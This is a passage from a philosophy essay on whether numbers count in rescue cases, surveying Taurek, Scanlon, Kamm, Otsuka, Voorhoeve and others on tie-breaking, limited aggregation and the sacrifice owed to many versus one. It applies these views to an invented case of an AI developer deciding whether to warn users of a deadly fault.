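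Under Scanlon's own principle, too, an added person can make no difference to the decision. Suppose Diane joins Bob and Christine, and there is enough medicine for all three. The rescuer must save the larger group, just as she had to before Diane came. If Christine can complain that Taurek's rescuer would have made the decision in the same way without her, Diane can make the same complaint about Scanlon's rescuer. Scanlon might answer that Diane would have broken the tie if Christine had been absent. But a follower of Taurek can reply that if Bob had been absent, Christine's presence would have ensured that the rescuer did not have to save Alan.

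Muñoz reaches a similar conclusion by looking at voting rules. The tie-breaking argument depends not only on equality but also on the rule that one extra vote always breaks a tie. Majority rule has this feature. A two-thirds rule does not, yet nobody would say that it treats some voters as inferior. So a rescuer can treat Christine as an equal without letting her decide the outcome.

These replies clear Taurek of the charge of unfairness. Most people will still feel that Christine ought to make the particular difference Scanlon had in mind, but if they do, they already believe that numbers count, and the argument has given them no reason to believe it.

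### Otsuka's objection

Otsuka (2000) makes a different criticism in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*. Bob's claim and Christine's claim each tie with Alan's when compared with it individually. Christine's claim breaks the tie only if Bob's is already balancing Alan's, so Bob's and Christine's claims prevail only in combination. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, quotes Otsuka's conclusion that Scanlon is appealing to "the claim of a group of individuals", which the individualist restriction forbids.

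Rahul Kumar replied that Bob has no joint claim with Christine and is just lucky to be in her company. That describes Bob's position fairly, but it doesn't explain why his luck should matter to the rescuer unless two claims outweigh one.

Iwao Hirose tried to rescue the conclusion with another argument of Kamm's. It compares three outcomes:

- X: only Alan survives.
- Y: only Bob survives.
- Z: Bob and Christine survive.

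X and Y are equally good, because impartiality gives us no reason to prefer Alan to Bob. Z is better than Y, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So Z is better than X, and we can reach this conclusion without adding up claims.

Brooks, who sides with Otsuka, objects that Y is not a real option, since a rescuer who can save Bob can always save Christine too. This objection is weak, because people often compare two flats by way of a third that they can't afford. The argument is more vulnerable at its first step. As Muñoz notes, it treats equal lives as interchangeable, so that whatever is better than Bob's survival must also be better than Alan's. Taurek's followers can deny this by saying that neither X nor Y is better than the other, without granting that the two are exactly equal in value. Z may then be better than Y without being better than X. Even if the argument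 works, it shows only that one outcome is better than another, and no single person can raise that as an objection on her own behalf. The argument is therefore more useful to Kamm, who is not a contractualist, than to Scanlon.

One problem is that "balancing" is a metaphor, and Doggett tries three ways of spelling it out. If it is a procedure rescuers must follow, then doctors who simply check which group is bigger have been deciding wrongly for years, which is hard to believe. If it means that Alan's need and Bob's need cancel each other and leave only Christine's, then her arrival somehow destroys the reason to save Bob. The third reading is that the reasons to save Bob and Christine combine and outweigh the reason to save Alan. This explains the verdict, but it is exactly what Otsuka objected to. It also has trouble with cases where the added benefit is small. Suppose a rescuer can save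 either Fred's life or George's, and saving George would leave enough medicine to save Helga's finger. If reasons simply combine, the rescuer must let Fred die for the sake of Helga's finger. Doggett and Kamm both reject that result, as most people do in the similar case of a sore throat.

### Kamm's reply and virtual divisibility

Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, returned to Otsuka's criticism by asking what balancing and tie-breaking mean in different kinds of case, and by distinguishing several ideas called pairwise comparison. The charge of combining claims is less of a problem for her than for Scanlon, because in the passage Doggett quotes she claims only that the unpaired people *help* to determine the outcome, and no theory of hers requires each of them to determine it alone.

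She also describes a method she calls virtual divisibility, which treats a benefit that comes whole as if it came in parts. Suppose one patient would regain the use of two arms and another the use of one. One of the first patient's arms balances the second patient's arm, and the first patient's other arm breaks the tie. Anyone who thinks the first patient should have the treatment is already balancing and breaking ties, even though only two people are involved.

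Kamm applies this to Otsuka's case of the doctor with three pills, whose choices form a cycle because she always favours whoever has more to gain. Kamm argues that ranking people by the size of their benefit depends on a hidden kind of balancing. People who refuse to let numbers count reject balancing, so they have reason to reject the ranking too, which would prevent the cycle. Otsuka had anticipated this reply in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* and rejected it because anyone who accepts it can no longer say that a rescuer ought to save one person's life rather than spare another person paralysis, which is even harder to believe than Taurek's view about numbers.

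None of this repairs Scanlon's argument. The two arms belong to one patient, who can complain of losing both, but nobody stands to lose both Bob's life and Christine's. In a 2002 reply to critics, which Zhang quotes, Scanlon wrote that when he finished the book he was "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation", and that this part had seemed to him its least satisfactory.

### Two against one, and eight billion against one

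Suppose, though, that the tie-breaking argument is sound, and that an engineer can call only one of two clinics. One patient is in danger at the first clinic and two are in danger at the second. The engineer must then call the second clinic, because one patient there balances the patient at the first and the other breaks the tie.

If the second side has 8 billion people, one of them balances the lone patient, another breaks the tie, and the rest make no difference. The engineer gets the same verdict as before, for the same reason. Zhang objects that, on Scanlon's view, each member of the larger group has an equally strong complaint whether the group has two members or a billion, while many people think that each member's claim to rescue gets stronger as the imbalance grows.

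Hirose's version does slightly better. Each additional survivor makes the outcome better, so saving three people is better than saving two, which is better than saving one. But this only ranks the outcomes. It doesn't show how much better one is than another, so a developer can't use it to decide whether reaching another thousand people is worth another million dollars.

That matters because the running pair of cases contains no rival group. One public notice reaches everybody, and the consideration against it is its cost to the developer. In the invented figures, the developer can be required to give up at most $10 million for one person's claim, but the warning would cost $50 million. The first person's claim falls $40 million short, so there is no tie for the second person to break. The tie-breaking argument was designed to avoid the question of aggregation, which is whether several claims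 that would each lose to the cost separately can defeat it together.

The argument therefore supports a rule about whom to warn first when the developer can't warn everyone at once, but not the claim that the developer must sacrifice more for 8 billion people than for one.

### Choosing before anyone knows who is where

Jay Wallace has tried to reconcile contractualism with a duty to save the greater number by asking what people would accept before they know their position. Each person is more likely to end up in the larger group, so each has a reason of her own to want rescuers to go there. Taurek allowed this reasoning for islanders who share a rescue ship, while Wallace offers it as a general defence of the duty.

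Fischer's *Counting People and Making People Count* (2020) examines this defence and finds it unsuccessful. Fischer also doubts the duty itself and offers two everyday cases in which saving the smaller number seems permissible. Arguments like Wallace's have one weak point, which is that Alan knows he is alone when the emergency comes. He can agree that the rule would have been a good bet beforehand and still ask why he should die for a bet he never made.

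Barnett's *Save the Five* doesn't rely on imagined agreement, because its rescuer doesn't know who is alone on the small island. She presses the better of two buttons for each of the six people, which in effect sends the ship to the larger island. A follower of Taurek might object that six small choices are not the same as one large one. Barnett therefore recasts them as a single choice among sixty-four options, one for every way of assigning the two buttons to six people. For any option that gives someone the worse button, there is another that gives that person the better one without changing anyone else's chances. Only the option with six better buttons has no such alternative.

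The stubborn follower could still reply that the rescuer must choose that option when there are sixty-four, but not when the only choice is between the two islands. Barnett thinks it odd that removing options nobody wanted could release her from a duty. But an example of Otsuka's shows that this can happen for a good reason. Suppose a rescuer has a drug that can save any one of three people, A, B and C, and then finds a herb that makes it strong enough to save any two. She must now save two, because if she saved only A, she could have saved someone else as well. If she then learns that B and C are the only two she can save together, this objection to saving only A no longer applies, and someone who refuses to count can consistently permit her to do so.

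But this doesn't help against Barnett. In Otsuka's example, A dies if the rescuer saves the other two, so their interests conflict with his. In the case of the two islands, going to the larger one is better for each of the six people, as far as the rescuer can tell. A follower of Taurek who still sees no duty to go there has to deny that the rescuer should improve people's chances when nobody has to give anything up, and this denial has little to do with refusing to count.

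Wallace's and Barnett's arguments both give each person a stake that varies with the numbers. Suppose *n* people are in one place and one is in another, and each of them is equally likely to be the one alone. A rule of warning the larger group gives each a chance of *n* / (*n* + 1), and a rule of warning the smaller gives 1 / (*n* + 1). The difference is

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

With one person on each side, this difference is zero, so nobody has any reason to prefer either rule. With two against one it is a third, and with five against one, two-thirds. With 8 billion against one it is very nearly 1, the difference between almost certain survival and almost certain death. Each person's reason to want the larger group warned first grows with the size of that group, but it only triples from two against one to 8 billion against one, and it can never exceed the value of her own life to her.

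In the running pair of cases, a notice removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each person who reads it, whether that is one user or 8 billion. Each person's benefit doesn't grow because other people have read it too.

### How much would the rescuer give up for each person?

Zhang has a more ambitious proposal. He thinks critics of contractualism confuse the reasons people may give for accepting or rejecting a rule with what the rule tells rescuers to do. The individualist restriction applies only to the reasons, and a single person may have good reasons of her own to want a rule that tells rescuers to count how many people they can save. A large total can also give someone a personal complaint, even though the total itself is not the complaint. Zhang compares this with a plan to fill the Grand Canyon with rubbish. The canyon's value doesn't belong to anyone in particular, but a person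 who wants to visit it has a personal reason to object.

The complaint he has in mind is about equal consideration. Suppose a hospital would spend only half as much to save B's life as to save A's, although there is no relevant difference between them. B can complain that the hospital treats his life as less important, and his evidence is that it would give up less to save him.

In the case of Alan, Bob and Christine, a rescuer who saves Alan lets two people die, whereas saving Bob would have meant letting only Alan die. Bob can therefore ask why she was no more willing to save him when one person would die than to save Alan when two would. Christine can ask the same question, and each asks on their own behalf, not for the pair. Tossing a coin doesn't answer their question, because a rescuer who tosses a coin is as willing to let two people die to save Alan as to let one die to save Bob.

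Here there is no limit to how much numbers can matter. If Bob belongs to a group of *n* people, saving Alan means that *n* people die, while saving Bob's group means that only Alan dies. Zhang argues that Bob has a stronger complaint in a group of a million than in a group of two, because the rescuer has treated him and Alan more unequally. With 8 billion people on Bob's side, the inequality would be 8 billion to one. On this account, failing to save a larger group wrongs more people and wrongs each of them more seriously.

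A critic could turn Otsuka's objection against Zhang. Bob stands to lose the same thing in any group, and his complaint gets stronger only because other people would die with him. Zhang can reply that Bob is still complaining about his own treatment, which is all the restriction requires. This seems a good answer to the charge that Zhang breaks contractualism's rules. But the argument assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek denied. It will appeal to people who already believe in such totals and want to know why each person in the larger group has been wronged, but it won't persuade people who don't believe in them.

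The proposal also applies when the burden of a warning falls on an outsider. Suppose the notice would destroy an innocent contractor's career, and this would be a greater loss to him than a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is to any one user. Zhang's second principle, for unequal stakes, is that what an agent would give up for each person must not be out of proportion to what each has at stake. If the developer keeps quiet for the contractor's sake in the one-person case, it gives up 0.001 of an expected life, and the user may have no complaint. In the billions case, it gives up 8 million expected lives for one career. Each user could then object that the developer's concern for the contractor is out of proportion to its concern for her. This is the third of the five places where numbers might matter, and on Zhang's argument they do matter there.

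Zhang's argument is less useful against a developer that is protecting itself. His rescuer chooses between strangers and gives up nothing herself, and he forbids unequal consideration only where there is no special justification for it. David had such a justification for keeping his own drug, because he was entitled to care more about his own life than about the lives of five strangers. A developer will say that it may likewise care more about its own survival than about its users' safety. Its case is weaker than David's because it created the danger, but that is also true when only one person is at risk. If a developer may refuse to spend $50 million to warn one person, nothing in Zhang's argument rules out its refusing to spend the same amount to warn everybody, unless its permission to favour itself shrinks as the number of people at risk grows.

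## Can small losses to billions outweigh a grave danger to a few?

Larger numbers can also count against a warning, because warnings worry people, sometimes turn out to be false alarms, and may deprive people of a product they find useful.

Suppose an AI assistant has a billion users, and its developer learns that a fault is about to kill one of them, who depends on an unusual medical device. The developer doesn't know who she is, so it can warn her in time only by interrupting the service for everybody for ten minutes. Together the users would lose ten billion minutes, about 19,000 years, or nearly 240 lifetimes of eighty years. If small losses add up without limit, perhaps the developer should keep quiet and let her die. Most people find this conclusion repugnant, and many philosophers have looked for a way to avoid it without entirely disregarding how many people are affected.

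### The transmitter room

The best-known case of this kind comes from Scanlon's 1998 book. Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped in the transmitter room with heavy equipment on his arm. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If it waits an hour for the match to end, his injuries will get no worse, but he will be in agony until then. Scanlon thought the station must free him at once, however many people are watching.

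In 1998 he explained this by pairwise comparison, since no single viewer's loss comes close to an hour of agony. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, kept the verdict but said it was a mistake to have barred aggregation altogether. On his revised view, the user with the medical device may object to a principle that lets the developer keep quiet, but she must consider everyone else's reasons for wanting that principle. Those reasons can add up for her, just as a father has more reason to go home early if his wife wants help and his daughter also wants him to hear her music practice. Under the individualist restriction, the other users still cannot pool their lost minutes into an objection of their own.

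Scanlon therefore needs another explanation of why a billion interruptions don't defeat the endangered user's objection. He answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint them, just as an emergency can be a good enough reason to break a promise. The company's obligation to each viewer therefore lapses, so there are no obligations left to add up. But the number of viewers matters when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching.

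By the same reasoning, a developer with a billion subscribers should install routine updates at quiet times, but it can't cite their subscriptions as a reason to leave someone to die. Scanlon's theory is weaker for having no general account of which interests are relevant. He accepts that whether an interest is relevant is broadly a moral question, so a critic may suspect that the theory assumes the verdict it is meant to explain.

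### What each person would have to put up with

Under Kamm's more definite test, no number of losses can outweigh another person's life if each person has a duty to suffer their loss to save it. She holds that anyone who is otherwise fine has this duty when the loss is very small, such as a sore throat.

In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve explains this by asking us to imagine being each person involved in turn, with as much concern for ourselves as morality allows. Someone who could either avoid a sore throat or save a stranger's life would have to save the stranger. The same is true of everyone else facing a sore throat, and the dying person agrees. Comparing claims one to one therefore leads everyone to favor saving the life, and an impartial rescuer ought to respect that.

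An arm is different, because many people think you may keep your arm even if a stranger will die as a result. Voorhoeve proposes that in such cases the rescuer may consider the numbers. Kamm comes close to accepting this when she suggests that a government might fund research into a disease that withers many people's arms rather than one that takes ten years of life from a few. Elsewhere, she denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death. Voorhoeve calls it absurd to expect Britain's National Health Service to follow that advice. He seems to be right. You may surely save yourself from lifelong paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so Kamm's own test does not support her stricter verdict.

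Applied to warnings, the test excludes minor losses, since any user would have to accept a ten-minute interruption, an anxious evening or the loss of a favourite app if it saved someone's life. But a blind user who relies on the assistant to cross the road might lose more than she would have to give up for a stranger, in which case her claim counts.

Kamm also thinks that a very small loss shouldn't even break a tie between two lives. In her sore throat case, a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, argue that the rescuer should toss a coin for the sake of fairness. A coin toss would give the first person a 50 per cent chance of living. If the rescuer lets the sore throat break the tie, the first person loses that chance, and no number of sore throats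 can outweigh that loss.

Bourguignon and Mossé add that their explanation creates new problem cases, even for theories that seemed to deal with the original one. This could happen because the first person forgoes only half a chance of living. A harm too small to compete with a whole life might still compete with half a chance of one, and a theory that compares every harm with a whole life would wrongly ignore that harm.

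### Counting only the claims that are close enough

In 1998 Scanlon suggested that the number of people affected might matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Philosophers often call this the Close Enough View. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) considered this view but thought that utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how badly off people are, rather than by adding up benefits. A ban on adding up benefits could favour giving one contented person thirty more years of life over giving ten more years each to a million people who would otherwise die young.

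This is a good objection to banning aggregation completely, but giving priority to the worse off doesn't help the woman with the medical device. Giving her claim extra weight only raises the number of lost minutes needed to outweigh it. A theory that protects her no matter how many minutes are lost has to exclude some claims from the total.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed such a theory and called it Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, developed the test that decides which claims to exclude. As a procedure, the theory has five steps:

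1. List everyone whose well-being depends on the choice. Each of them has a claim.
2. Work out which claims compete.
3. Judge the strength of each claim, from the person's gain if helped and her position if not.
4. Compare each claim with the strongest claim competing against it. If the person could permissibly put her own claim first in a choice between just those two, her claim is relevant. Otherwise, set it aside.
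5. Add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a developer finds three faults in its system and has time to fix only one. The first will kill one person, the second will leave 1,000 people paraplegic, and the third will waste ten minutes for each of a billion people. Say a death has a weight of 1, a case of paraplegia 0.01, and ten lost minutes one ten-millionth. These weights are invented, but any others would work in the same way.

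| Harm the developer could prevent | People affected | Weight of each claim | Total if every claim counts | Total of relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraplegia | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten lost minutes | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0 |

If every claim counts, the developer should save a billion people ten minutes each rather than prevent one death or 1,000 cases of paraplegia. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, it should prevent the paraplegias. You may save yourself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so the 1,000 paraplegia claims are relevant, and together they outweigh the death. Nobody may let a stranger die to save themselves ten minutes, so the billion smaller claims don't count. If only fifty people faced paraplegia, their claims would together weigh half as much as the death, and the developer should prevent the death.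 If the choice were only between the death and the lost minutes, it should prevent the death however many people lost ten minutes.

Voorhoeve limits his discussion to public bodies that relieve natural harms and know what each option will lead to. A developer rarely knows that much, and a tiny chance of death might seem to give someone only a weak claim. The developer has also caused the danger, which gives the people at risk a further complaint. The woman with the device has a claim that outweighs a billion lost minutes even without that complaint, but the complaint could matter if saving her left other people badly injured.

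### When a small loss is not small for everyone

Voorhoeve responds to an objection from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who pointed out that every public health system spends money on minor ailments that it could spend on saving lives. Hardly anyone protests, so perhaps people don't believe in excluding minor claims. Voorhoeve first replies that minor ailments occasionally become serious. A cold can turn into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this is bound to happen to somebody. He also suggests that citizens may pay more towards a system that treats their minor ailments, in which case the treatment takes nothing from people with fatal illnesses.

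The first reply matters a great deal for warnings. Suppose one user in a million will misread the notice, stop taking a medicine she needs and become disabled for life. Among a billion users, that is 1,000 people. Their claims are relevant, and if each has the same weight as a case of paraplegia in the table, together they would outweigh nine deaths. The size of the audience therefore matters even if minor worries never add up, because a very large audience will almost certainly include some people the warning harms badly. This gives the developer a strong reason to word the notice carefully, or to send it only to people with the device if it can find them. It gives the developer a much weaker reason to tell nobody, since a better notice would protect both groups.

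Small losses can also add up for the same person. One ten-minute interruption is trivial, but one every day would take about sixty hours a year from each user, and people who get an alarm every day soon stop reading them. Scanlon's theory handles this well. In assessing a duty to give aid, he considers what living under the duty would be like for people, not just the burden on one occasion. A rule that required an alarm for every remote danger might burden each user more than it benefited her in safety, so each could reject it on her own behalf. This conclusion doesn't require adding up different people's losses. But this argument doesn't excuse a developer from giving a warning when it knows its system is about to kill someone.

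### Headaches, lives and consistent choices

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death. He thinks most people already accept something similar, because they oppose a lower speed limit for the sake of convenience even though it would save lives. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that every driver gets the benefit of a faster road in exchange for a small risk, whereas the woman with the device would lose her life and get nothing in return.

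Norcross makes a more troubling argument in small steps. One death is less bad than a large number of slightly lesser harms. Those are less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder harms, and so on down to mild headaches. If every step is correct, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

One way to deny that enough headaches can outweigh a grave harm is to limit how much headaches can add up to. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, objects that the limit would have to apply to serious harms as well. Beyond some very large number of people, there would be almost no reason to save one more from a severe disability. A rescuer might then have to save a billion people from the disability and cure one person's headache, rather than save a billion and one from the disability.

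Limited aggregation resists in a different way, by making what a rescuer should do depend on her options. Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead all object to this. Voorhoeve illustrates the objection with the loss of a finger, which he assumes is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. A rescuer can save either 1,000 people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, she should save the fingers. She then discovers that she could save one person's life instead. The fingers no longer count, because they are not relevant to a death, so she must now save the 1,000 from paraplegia. The chance to save the dying person changes what she should do, even though she still lets that person die. It seems strange that she should make an effort to find out whether she has this chance, and stranger still that she shows respect for the dying person by helping somebody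 else.

Voorhoeve replies with an example. A woman with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because it would disrupt her life for months. Then an old friend she once promised to put up asks to stay. She may no longer leave the room empty, but she may give it to the asylum seeker instead, since that would do much more good. The friend's request changes what she ought to do even if he doesn't get the room, so if she had mislaid the email with his request, she would have had a good reason to look for it.

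This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality. The dying man could fairly complain if the rescuer let him die to save other people's fingers, but he can't complain in the same way if she saves people from paraplegia. A case in *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* is harder to explain. Three ships carry one, 1,000 and a million passengers, and the fewer passengers a ship carries, the graver the harm they face. The ships follow one another round three islands until a random failure strands each at a different island. The rescuer can reach the nearest island quickly or a more distant one after a stressful delay, but she can't reach the third.

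Under limited aggregation, the rescuer should choose the 1,000 over the one and the million over the 1,000, but the one over the million, because the million passengers' harms are too slight to count against his. The ships sail in an order that makes the more distant island the right choice on this view wherever they stop. Now suppose the rescuer doesn't know which ship is where. Each passenger is equally likely to be on either island, so going to the nearer one gives everyone the same chance of rescue as going to the farther one, without the delay. Every passenger has a reason to want her to go there, yet she knows that with full information she would have to go to the other. This is a more serious problem than the one about fingers, because the longer journey is in no one's interests.

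### When both sides are mixed

In most of these examples, everyone on the same side faces the same harm. Real groups are usually mixed, and Tomlin shows in *On Limited Aggregation* that this causes problems. The fourth step of Voorhoeve's procedure compares each claim with the strongest one competing against it. Suppose a dying man and one person with a mild impairment are on one side, while ten people with severe impairments and a billion with mild ones are on the other. The single mild claim counts because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, but the billion mild claims don't count because they compete with a death. If the two sides were otherwise almost evenly balanced, that one person's claim could decide the outcome, even though a billion people on the other side have the same claim.

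A natural repair is to compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side, so that equal claims count equally. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from mild impairments rather than ten people from severe ones. The crew then learns that a dying person has joined the hundred. His claim makes the mild ones irrelevant, and it can't outweigh the ten severe ones alone, so under this rule the crew should turn around and save the ten. The hundred become less likely to be rescued because a dying man is with them, which is hard to defend.

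Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that no version of limited aggregation can escape such results. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates Horton's argument with hospital wards. In this example, lost fingers are irrelevant to a death, but lost limbs are relevant, and five lost limbs outweigh one death. Ward A has a dying patient and Ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger, so the hospital should treat Ward A. Then 100 patients who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. If the hospital compares the five limbs with the death, and the 1,000 fingers with the 100 limbs, the harms in Ward B outweigh those in Ward A both times. The hospital should then treat Ward B instead, even though Ward A gained twenty times as many new patients. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable theory can have this result.

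A theory that avoids that odd feature will have another. Taken separately, five lost limbs outweigh a death, and 1,000 lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. Suppose the hospital moves the patients who would lose limbs or fingers into one ward, and those who would die or become paraplegic into another. A theory that handles the previous example correctly will favour the second ward, even though each group in it was outweighed before the move. Horton thinks this can't be right. He imagines a rescuer with two pairs of buttons. Under such a theory, her choice seems to depend on whether her arms are long enough to press one button in each pair at once.

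Steuwer proposes balancing claims against one another, starting with the strongest, and giving the person with the strongest claim a veto. She can exclude any kind of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would prevent her rescue. In the lifeboat case, the mild claims are on the dying person's side, so he has no reason to exclude them and the boat keeps going. In Ward A, the dying patient excludes the claims about fingers, and her ward still takes priority. Steuwer bases the veto on respect. Telling a dying person that the rescuers are busy preventing headaches would trivialise her death, but telling her that they are saving many people from paraplegia would not.

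Hart prefers to match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. This matches the five lost limbs in Ward B with five of the hundred in Ward A, and leaves nothing to outweigh the death. He also argues that Steuwer's theory faces a version of the problem about added patients.

Both accept that groups that lose separately can win when combined. They show that no form of limited aggregation can avoid this, because the same patients can also be divided so that the other ward wins both comparisons. The death then outweighs the fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh the five lost limbs. Hart compares this to football, where a team with the better player in every position can lose to a team that plays well together. He also thinks the buttons are a poor analogy, because a rescuer who can choose freely within each pair is making two separate decisions, whether or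 not she can reach both pairs at once. They become one decision only if pressing one button disables another.

Horton has also argued that limited aggregation goes wrong over a series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that Horton's argument relies on doubtful principles about how choices made at different times must fit together. Those principles conflict, for example, with ordinary views about when people may put themselves first.

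A developer might well have to choose between mixed groups, for example if it could issue only one of two security updates tonight and each would prevent some grave harms and many slight ones. No version of the theory is simple enough to apply to that choice with much confidence. But these puzzles don't affect the choice between one user's life and ten minutes of everyone else's time, because all the versions give the same answer there.

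### What people judge in surveys and in practice

Voorhoeve reports a 2015 online survey by K. Rueger of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. Rueger asked them whether there is a number of people large enough that one should save them from paraplegia rather than save one young adult's life, and then asked the same question with a mild headache lasting a day in place of paraplegia.

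Of the respondents, 63.9 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could, a view that fits only limited aggregation. Another 31.2 per cent said neither could outweigh a life, and only 4.1 per cent said both could, as a utilitarian would. The other 0.8 per cent said headaches could but paraplegia could not. So about 95 per cent denied that any number of headaches could outweigh a life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample doesn't represent the general public, and probably doesn't represent philosophers either, since people interested in the question were more likely to take part.

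In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth ahead of treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal, and the public was outraged. Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the people who would die, not to any principle about relevant claims. Voorhoeve replies that his theory rests on compassion too, because it starts by taking up each person's point of view. The outrage fits his theory, but a failure to grasp how many teeth were involved would explain it equally well.

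### Can anyone picture a billion people?

The survey asked about any number at all, and people are bad at responding to large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer hardly changed with the number of birds at risk: $80 for 2,000, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. They seemed to respond more to the proportion saved than to the number of lives.

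Insensitivity of this kind could produce the pattern that Rueger found. Suppose different people's harms add up, so that a hundred cases of paraplegia or ten million headaches are as bad as one death. Suppose also that people can't grasp numbers above a few thousand. They would correctly judge that enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, because they can imagine a hundred people, but wrongly deny that enough headaches do, because they can't imagine ten million. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether most people believe in limited aggregation or merely fail to grasp large numbers. The same doubt applies to judgements about human extinction.

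Wu uses the difficulty of imagining large numbers to argue against limited aggregation itself. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, he describes a stagehand who collapses just before an opera. Surely someone must help him at once, even if this delays the show for a googol people, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Wu then asks how much the same delay would matter if it happened because the stage manager was busy chatting. If it would matter enormously, our intuitions about huge numbers are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust them about the stagehand either. If it would matter very little, that suggests different people's losses never add up. Either answer gives little support to limited aggregation as a compromise.

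Wu leans towards the view that harms to different people never add up. He borrows a comparison from Taurek, who observed that sprinting ability doesn't add up across people. Two slow runners have no combined ability to compare with Usain Bolt's. Wu thinks the moral importance of what happens to people may be similar, although he admits that a thousand deaths seem disastrous in a way that one death doesn't.

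A defender of limited aggregation can answer that Wu asks the wrong question about the delay. Steuwer and Voorhoeve offer theories about whom to help, not about how bad events are. They can accept that a delay for a googol people would be very bad and still deny that it could justify leaving the stagehand on the floor. This answer weakens the argument, but it also means that they can't rely only on people's intuitions about the case. They must explain why such a bad event doesn't justify leaving him there.

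We can apply Kamm's test without picturing a billion people. We need only imagine one user and ask whether she would be obliged to give up ten minutes to save a stranger's life. An aggregationist can agree that she would and still insist that a developer deciding for a billion people faces a different choice. But the developer could not then claim to be keeping quiet on its users' behalf, since none of them would be entitled to ask for its silence.

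## Must a developer sacrifice more when more people are in danger?

Even if a developer cannot justify its silence by citing its users' convenience, it may still cite its own losses. A warning can destroy sales, bring lawsuits and force the company to withdraw its main product. Nearly everyone accepts some limit on how much a developer must lose to warn one person. Philosophers disagree about whether that limit rises with the number of people in danger and, if so, how fast.

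Suppose that the most the developer must give up to warn the single user in the one-person case is $10,000, and that the warning would cost $10 billion in both cases. That is a million times the limit, so the developer may keep quiet when only one user is at risk. In the billions case, the same $10 billion is $1.25 for each person warned.

Some readers will find even $10,000 too much to ask. Writers on medical ethics often say that people must rescue others only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, doubt this. Many people think that a man must push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that will save a child caught on the tracks. Psychiatrists must warn the targets of dangerous patients, although American doctors who break confidentiality can face civil or criminal liability. The argument below doesn't depend on the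 exact value of K, as long as K is far below $10 billion.

### A crowd that asks for a sacrifice

Taurek imagines that a stranger could spare him some pain by volunteering to suffer a worse pain. He thinks it would be cowardly to ask. He thinks asking would be no less contemptible if the sacrifice also spared a second person, because the stranger has no reason to suffer the worse pain for either of them. Adding more people doesn't change this. Taurek is especially scornful of a member of the group who says he isn't thinking of himself, only of the awful sum of pain that the group will suffer. He concludes that if nobody in the group can give the stranger a good reason to make the sacrifice, the group can't either.

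By this reasoning, the most a developer must sacrifice stays at $10,000, however many people are in danger. None of the 8 billion could expect a company to lose $10 billion to remove her own one-in-a-thousand risk, so all of them together can't expect it either.

Taurek chose an example that helps his case, because the stranger would suffer more than anyone in the crowd and did nothing to cause their pain. The developer caused the fault and stands to lose money, while others may lose their lives. Taurek himself allowed that someone facing terrible agony might decently ask a stranger to accept a minor pain. These differences affect how high K should be, but a follower of Taurek can raise it accordingly and still say that it doesn't depend on the size of the crowd.

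The inference from each person to the crowd is more doubtful. When Taurek says that someone gives the stranger "no good reason", he could mean that she gives the stranger no reason at all, or that her reason is too weak to justify the sacrifice alone. If each person gives no reason at all, neither does the crowd. But every person the developer has endangered gives it a reason strong enough to require a loss of up to $10,000. Each of these reasons is too weak to require a loss of $10 billion, but together they might be strong enough, just as a railway may have good reason to run a train that it wouldn't run for any one passenger. Taurek has to reply that different people's reasons never combine in this way, but that is the claim in dispute, and the story of the crowd illustrates it without proving it.

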